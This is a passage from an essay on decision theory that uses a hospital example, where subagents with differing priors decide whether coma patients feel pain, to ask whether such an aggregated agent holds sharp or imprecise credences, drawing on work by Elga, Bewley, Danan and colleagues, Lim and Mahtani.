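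If A and B want the same things and have equal weights, the hospital averages their estimates, expects 20 units of good and gives the painkiller. A hospital with no subagents and a single credence of 0.5 in G would do the same, since 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20. The two hospitals would also make the same choice in every other decision about G, because averaging expected utilities gives the same answer as averaging the probabilities first. The hospital with subagents therefore has a precise credence in G, the 0.5 that comes from the mixture prior. It will keep that credence unless bets on other questions shift the weights.

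### Has the arbitrariness only moved?

The 0.5 came from weighting A and B equally, and no evidence about G can correct those weights. If A had a weight of 0.2 and B had 0.8, the hospital's credence would be 0.26 and it would withhold the painkiller. The decision depends on whether A's weight is above 1/4. Anyone who thought it arbitrary to pick a credence in G will probably think the same about picking the weights. In *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, Lim (2026) holds that when no data can shift weight between two priors, this reflects a real lack of knowledge about which prior is more plausible.

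Many philosophers conclude that an agent in this position shouldn't have a single probability. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, rejects that conclusion but gives a good example of its appeal. A stranger pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It would be odd to insist that the probability of the next thing being toothpaste is 54%, or any other exact figure, and a range such as 10% to 80% seems more honest. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, thinks that ambiguous or incomplete evidence doesn't justify symmetrical probabilities, even when the evidence is symmetrical. Joyce would presumably also object to equal weights for A and B.

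But a credence can be arbitrary without being imprecise. Elga argues that a perfectly rational agent always has sharp credences, but allows that the same evidence might permit several. On that view, a hospital at 0.5 and a hospital at 0.26 could both be rational. Using a range doesn't remove the arbitrariness, since someone has to decide which subagents to include and therefore where the range ends. Defenders of ranges can reply that choosing rough limits is less arbitrary than choosing a point. That seems right, but the hospital then needs a way to get from a range to a decision.

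### When the subagents want different things

Suppose A cares only about patients in the north wing and B only about patients in the south wing. Under the policy that Critch and Russell derived, the agent judges each subagent's interests by that subagent's own beliefs. With equal weights, giving the painkiller to a north-wing patient scores 0.5 × 60 = 30, and giving it to a south-wing patient scores 0.5 × (−20) = −10. The hospital therefore acts on a credence of 0.9 in the north wing and 0.1 in the south, and treats one patient but not the other, although they have the same condition.

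Sometimes one decision covers both wings. If the north wing has s₁ patients and the south wing has s₂, and A and B have weights w₁ and w₂, the hospital acts as if its credence in G were

(w₁ × s₁ × 0.9 + w₂ × s₂ × 0.1)/(w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂)

With equal weights, this is 0.5 if the wings are equally full and 0.18 if the north wing has 10 patients and the south has 90. If a decision affects only one wing, the weights cancel, so it doesn't matter that nobody had good grounds for choosing them.

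This hospital has a definite answer to every question, so its credences aren't imprecise in the way the toothpaste example suggests. If we model it with Critch and Russell's hidden coin, which decides whose beliefs are true and whose aims count, the hospital has a sharp credence of 0.5 in G. But the north wing matters only if the coin landed A's way, and in that case G has a probability of 0.9. Nobody could infer the 0.5 from how the hospital treats either wing.

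Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, prove that the hospital can't use the same credence in both wings if it has one utility function over outcomes and always does what its subagents unanimously favour. B doesn't care what happens in the north wing, so the hospital has to follow A there however bad the side effects are, and only a credence of 0.9 always leads it to do so. By the same reasoning, it needs a credence of 0.1 in the south wing. The hospital can avoid this conflict only by ignoring one subagent's interests completely, and replacing the single credence with a range doesn't change that.

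Danan and colleagues respond by weakening the unanimity requirement. They require the group to follow its members only when the members value all the possible outcomes in the same way, which excludes cases where people agree for opposite reasons, as Alice and Bob did when each expected to win the whole cake. The group's beliefs can then be any weighted average of its members' beliefs, or any range of such averages. In their example, the French government thinks the chance of severe warming under some policy is between 10% and 50%, and the British government thinks it is between 40% and 60%. The stricter rule would confine a joint European policy to chances between 40% and 50%, while the looser one allows anything from 10% to 60%.

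For A and B, the looser rule allows a credence of 0.5, 0.26, or the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9. Subagents that want the same things may therefore form an agent with imprecise credences, but their disagreement doesn't require it.

### A veto for every subagent

*Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences* (Bewley, 2011) describes a decision maker who has a set of probability distributions and abandons the status quo only if the change is better under every one of them. If each subagent supplies one distribution, any subagent can veto a change.

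Under this rule, the hospital's credence in G is a range, from 0.1 to 0.9. A and B both want to give the painkiller if its side effects do less than 10 units of harm, and both want to withhold it if they do more than 90. In between, the hospital keeps doing whatever it was already doing. Two hospitals with identical beliefs and aims could therefore treat their patients differently for ever if only one of them started out giving the painkiller.

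A painkiller with 25 units of side effects instead of 30 wouldn't change either hospital's practice. This insensitivity to a small improvement distinguishes an imprecise credence from indifference. A hospital with a sharp credence of 0.5 is indifferent when the side effects are exactly 50 units, so it would give the painkiller if they were even slightly milder.

The veto rule is attractive because nobody has to choose weights. But it lets a subagent with a millionth of the influence block a change as easily as one with half, so it reopens disagreements that betting had settled. In the bakery example, if A is right about how many loaves customers want, B's weight is almost zero after a year but never exactly zero, so B keeps its full veto. The bakery could expel subagents whose weight falls below some limit, but then the weights would matter again, and for a question like G they would still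 be the ones somebody picked at the start.

The hospital may also have to choose without a status quo to fall back on, as when it opens a new ward. Danan and colleagues show that almost any consistent way of extending the unanimous ranking amounts to scoring each option by a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected values. The more cautious the agent is about an option, the more weight the lowest value gets. Suppose a patient denied the painkiller suffers 90 units by A's estimate and 10 by B's, while a patient given it suffers 30 by both. The hospital gives the painkiller if the lowest value has a weight above 1/4. A's weight in the mixture prior has the same threshold, so the degree of caution plays the same role in this choice as the weight that nobody could justify.

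### Preparing for the worst

A fully cautious agent judges each option by the lowest expected value that any subagent assigns to it, then picks the option with the highest such value. Withholding the painkiller means a loss of 90 units by A's estimate, and giving it means a loss of 30 units, so the hospital gives it. It would keep doing so as long as the loss from side effects stayed below 90 units. For a treatment that does harm only if G is false, the hospital would use B's credence instead.

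*Robust Social Decisions* allows this approach for a group whose members all have sharp beliefs. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) shows that, for such groups, two unanimity conditions restrict the group's set of priors to weighted averages of its members' priors. The group is then cautious only about matters its members disagree on.

Worst-case choice causes problems when the agent learns something. Take again the fair coin, unrelated to G, that matches G if it lands heads and G is true, or tails and G is false. Suppose a treatment would do 15 units of good if the coin matches G and 10 units of harm if it doesn't. Before the toss, A and B both assign probability 1/2 to a match and expect a net 2.5 units of good, so the hospital plans to use the treatment.

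The coin lands heads. B now gives a match a probability of only 0.1 and expects 7.5 units of harm, so the hospital changes its mind. If the coin had landed tails, A would have expected 7.5 units of harm, and the hospital would also have changed its mind. The hospital can foresee this before the toss, and would give up as much as 2.5 units to avoid seeing the coin. A hospital using the mixture prior avoids this problem because its probability for a match is 0.5 both before and after the toss.

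The hospital could avoid changing its mind by choosing a complete plan before the toss and sticking to it. Giacomini and colleagues compare this approach with waiting for the data and then choosing the action with the best worst case. Under fairly general conditions, if the hospital plans ahead, no other plan will do at least as well in every situation and better in at least one. Waiting for the data doesn't guarantee this, but statisticians often do it because the calculations are much easier.

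Lim asks when waiting for the data stays faithful to the agent's original priors. Lim's main example can be put in terms of the drug trial. Suppose the drug is equally likely to add two months to younger patients' lives or take two months away. Subagent C thinks the drug affects older patients more weakly, adding or taking away one month, while subagent D thinks it affects them more strongly, adding or taking away three. Before the trial, C and D agree that prescribing the drug to older patients would do nothing on average.

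The trial then shows whether the drug helps or harms. If it helps, the lowest estimate for older patients is C's gain of one month. If it harms, the lowest estimate is D's loss of three months. The average is a loss of one month. A policy of prescribing the drug whatever the trial shows was therefore worth 0 before anyone planned a trial, and is worth −1 afterwards, even though the policy ignores the results.

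The extra pessimism arises because the agent takes C's opinion after one result and D's after the other. It therefore behaves as if it had a third subagent that expects a gain of one month if the drug helps and a loss of three if it harms. Neither C nor D believes this, and a subagent that did would value the policy at −1.

Lim's theorem covers sets of priors that all give the same forecast of the data, which is the kind of disagreement that betting can't settle. Waiting for the data preserves the original set if and only if, for any opinion in the set about what happens if the drug helps and any opinion in the set about what happens if it harms, some prior in the set combines the two. The set that Giacomini and Kitagawa used for the identified set meets this condition because it includes every possible opinion of this kind. So does a set that starts from one benchmark opinion and allows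 limited departures from it, separately for each result the trial could reveal. Lim also proves that, for sets like these, a more informative experiment is never worth less to the agent, so the agent would gain nothing by not seeing the coin.

The set of C, D and their weighted averages doesn't qualify, and neither does the set of A, B and theirs. The hospital could repair its set by adding subagents that think G is more likely after heads than after tails, or the reverse. One of these would expect 7.5 units of harm from the matching treatment even before the toss, so the hospital would refuse that treatment from the start. The hospital would then be consistent, but only by including subagents that think a coin toss is related to whether coma patients feel pain. Lim advises waiting for the data only when the set has the right structure to begin with.

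### Two bets worth $5

Elga's argument against imprecise credences needs no new evidence at all. Someone offers the agent two bets on a claim, one straight after the other, and explains the whole arrangement in advance. Applied to G, the bets are:

- a bet against G, which loses $10 if G is true and wins $15 if it is false;
- a bet on G, which wins $15 if G is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Together the two bets pay $5 whether or not G is true. An agent with a sharp credence in G takes the bet against G if that credence is below 0.6 and the bet on G if it is above 0.4, so it always takes at least one. Under the veto rule, A blocks the bet against G and B blocks the bet on G, because each expects the bet it blocks to lose $7.50. The agent therefore gets nothing, although A and B would both prefer the $5.

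Elga had ordinary claims in mind, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. Nobody will ever know whether G is true, so neither bet could pay out alone. But if the same person offers both bets, the two debts add up to a net $5 whether or not G is true, and that person can pay it at once. Settling bets together can also take money from an agent. Suppose it pays $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if G is true, and another $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if G is false. The seller can pay $1 for the pair and keep $0.20 without learning whether G is true.

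A bookmaker can therefore punish a subagent for incoherent credences even on a question that never resolves, but can't reward the subagent that is right. A would pay $0.90 and $0.10 for the two tickets, and B would pay $0.10 and $0.90. Each pays $1 and gets $1 back. The tickets can be cancelled against each other only because their combined payout is the same whether G is true or false, so that payout can't favour A's credence over B's.

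It is less clear that cancelling puts any pressure on an agent to have a sharp credence. An agent that knows how the bets work should value either bet alone at $0 and the pair at $5. So it would take both whatever it thought about G, even if it had no opinion.

The pressure is stronger when the stakes don't depend on anyone settling a bet. Suppose one change to the patients' care does 15 units of good if G is false and 10 units of harm if G is true, and another does 15 units of good if G is true and 10 units of harm if G is false. Making both changes would do each patient 5 units of good either way. If A vetoes one change and B vetoes the other, each patient loses that benefit, whether or not anyone ever finds out if G is true.

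### Can an imprecise agent take the $5?

Elga considers and rejects several rules that would stop an imprecise agent from turning down both bets. One rule is to bet according to the midpoint of the range. An agent with a range of 10% to 80% would then value a $100 ticket at exactly $45, which is the kind of precision the range was meant to avoid. Another rule is to shrink the range to fit each choice the agent makes, but then someone who puts on a raincoat would have to become more confident of rain.

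The agent could also make a plan and keep to it, or judge its choices as a sequence. Elga objects to both ideas with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Suppose she has refused one bet and is now considering the other. Her possible gains and losses are the same as if nobody had offered her the first bet, so it is hard to see why refusing it should affect what she does now.

Isaac Levi, a philosopher who defended imprecise credences, accepts that a rational agent may refuse both bets. Levi thinks nothing requires the agent to use the same probabilities for both choices. Elga finds this implausible but admits having no further argument against it.

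Several other defenders reply that a worst-case agent can get the $5 by thinking ahead. *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (Mahtani 2016) sets out their reasoning before criticising it. With credences of 0.9 and 0.1, the lowest expected values are as follows.

| | Then takes the bet on G | Then refuses the bet on G |
|---|---|---|
| Took the bet against G | $5 | −$7.50 |
| Refused the bet against G | −$7.50 | $0 |

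An agent that has taken the bet against G will also take the bet on G, and an agent that has refused the first bet will refuse the second. An agent that knows this is choosing between $5 and nothing at the start, so it takes both bets. Elga has since conceded that this argument works, but objects to the worst-case rule on other grounds.

Mahtani objects that people with imprecise credences can't predict their own choices so well. Someone might be offered, for 45 cents, a ticket worth $1 if it rains in London at midday on some distant New Year's Day. They may accept or refuse on a whim, and could easily have done the opposite. Mahtani regards this instability as typical of imprecise credences. If so, someone considering the bet against G doesn't know whether they will accept the bet on G, and the reasoning in the table can't begin.

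This seems a fair criticism of the reply as an account of people. It has less force against an agent whose subagents know one another's priors and follow a fixed rule, because such an agent can work out what it will do next. But the rule that gets the $5 here also made the hospital want to avoid seeing a coin.

Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, consider the principle that a group should respect its members' agreement even when some of them have no settled opinion. In most cases the full principle lets one member's tastes decide everything, because members can agree for different reasons even if they all have the same set of priors. A weaker version leads to rules under which the group keeps every combination of plausible priors. This supports keeping imprecision that members already have, but A and B have one sharp prior each, so the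 hospital has no unsettled opinions to respect.

### Choosing a whole policy

The veto rule loses the $5 only because the agent applies it to one bet at a time. If A and B vote on whole policies instead, both prefer taking the two bets to taking none, and neither uses a veto. Sally's case is also less of a problem here, because the agent that Critch and Russell describe carries out the policy it started with, while Sally has no reason to keep to a plan she no longer cares about.

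Another result from Danan and colleagues limits how much imprecision can remain after this step. If the subagents want the same things and the agent may choose between options at random, then any option that no alternative unanimously beats is best under some weighted average of the subagents' priors. An agent that chooses its whole policy this way therefore behaves throughout as if it had one sharp prior. Even a fully cautious agent does so if it plans ahead, since Giacomini and colleagues note that the plan with the best worst case is normally the best plan under the least favourable prior in the set.

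Someone watching the hospital would then see a single credence in G between 0.1 and 0.9, such as 0.5 or 0.26. The range would describe only the options A and B had when they chose the policy. They might have bargained over the starting weights. Elga's bets couldn't have helped them choose, because an agent with any of these credences can collect the $5.
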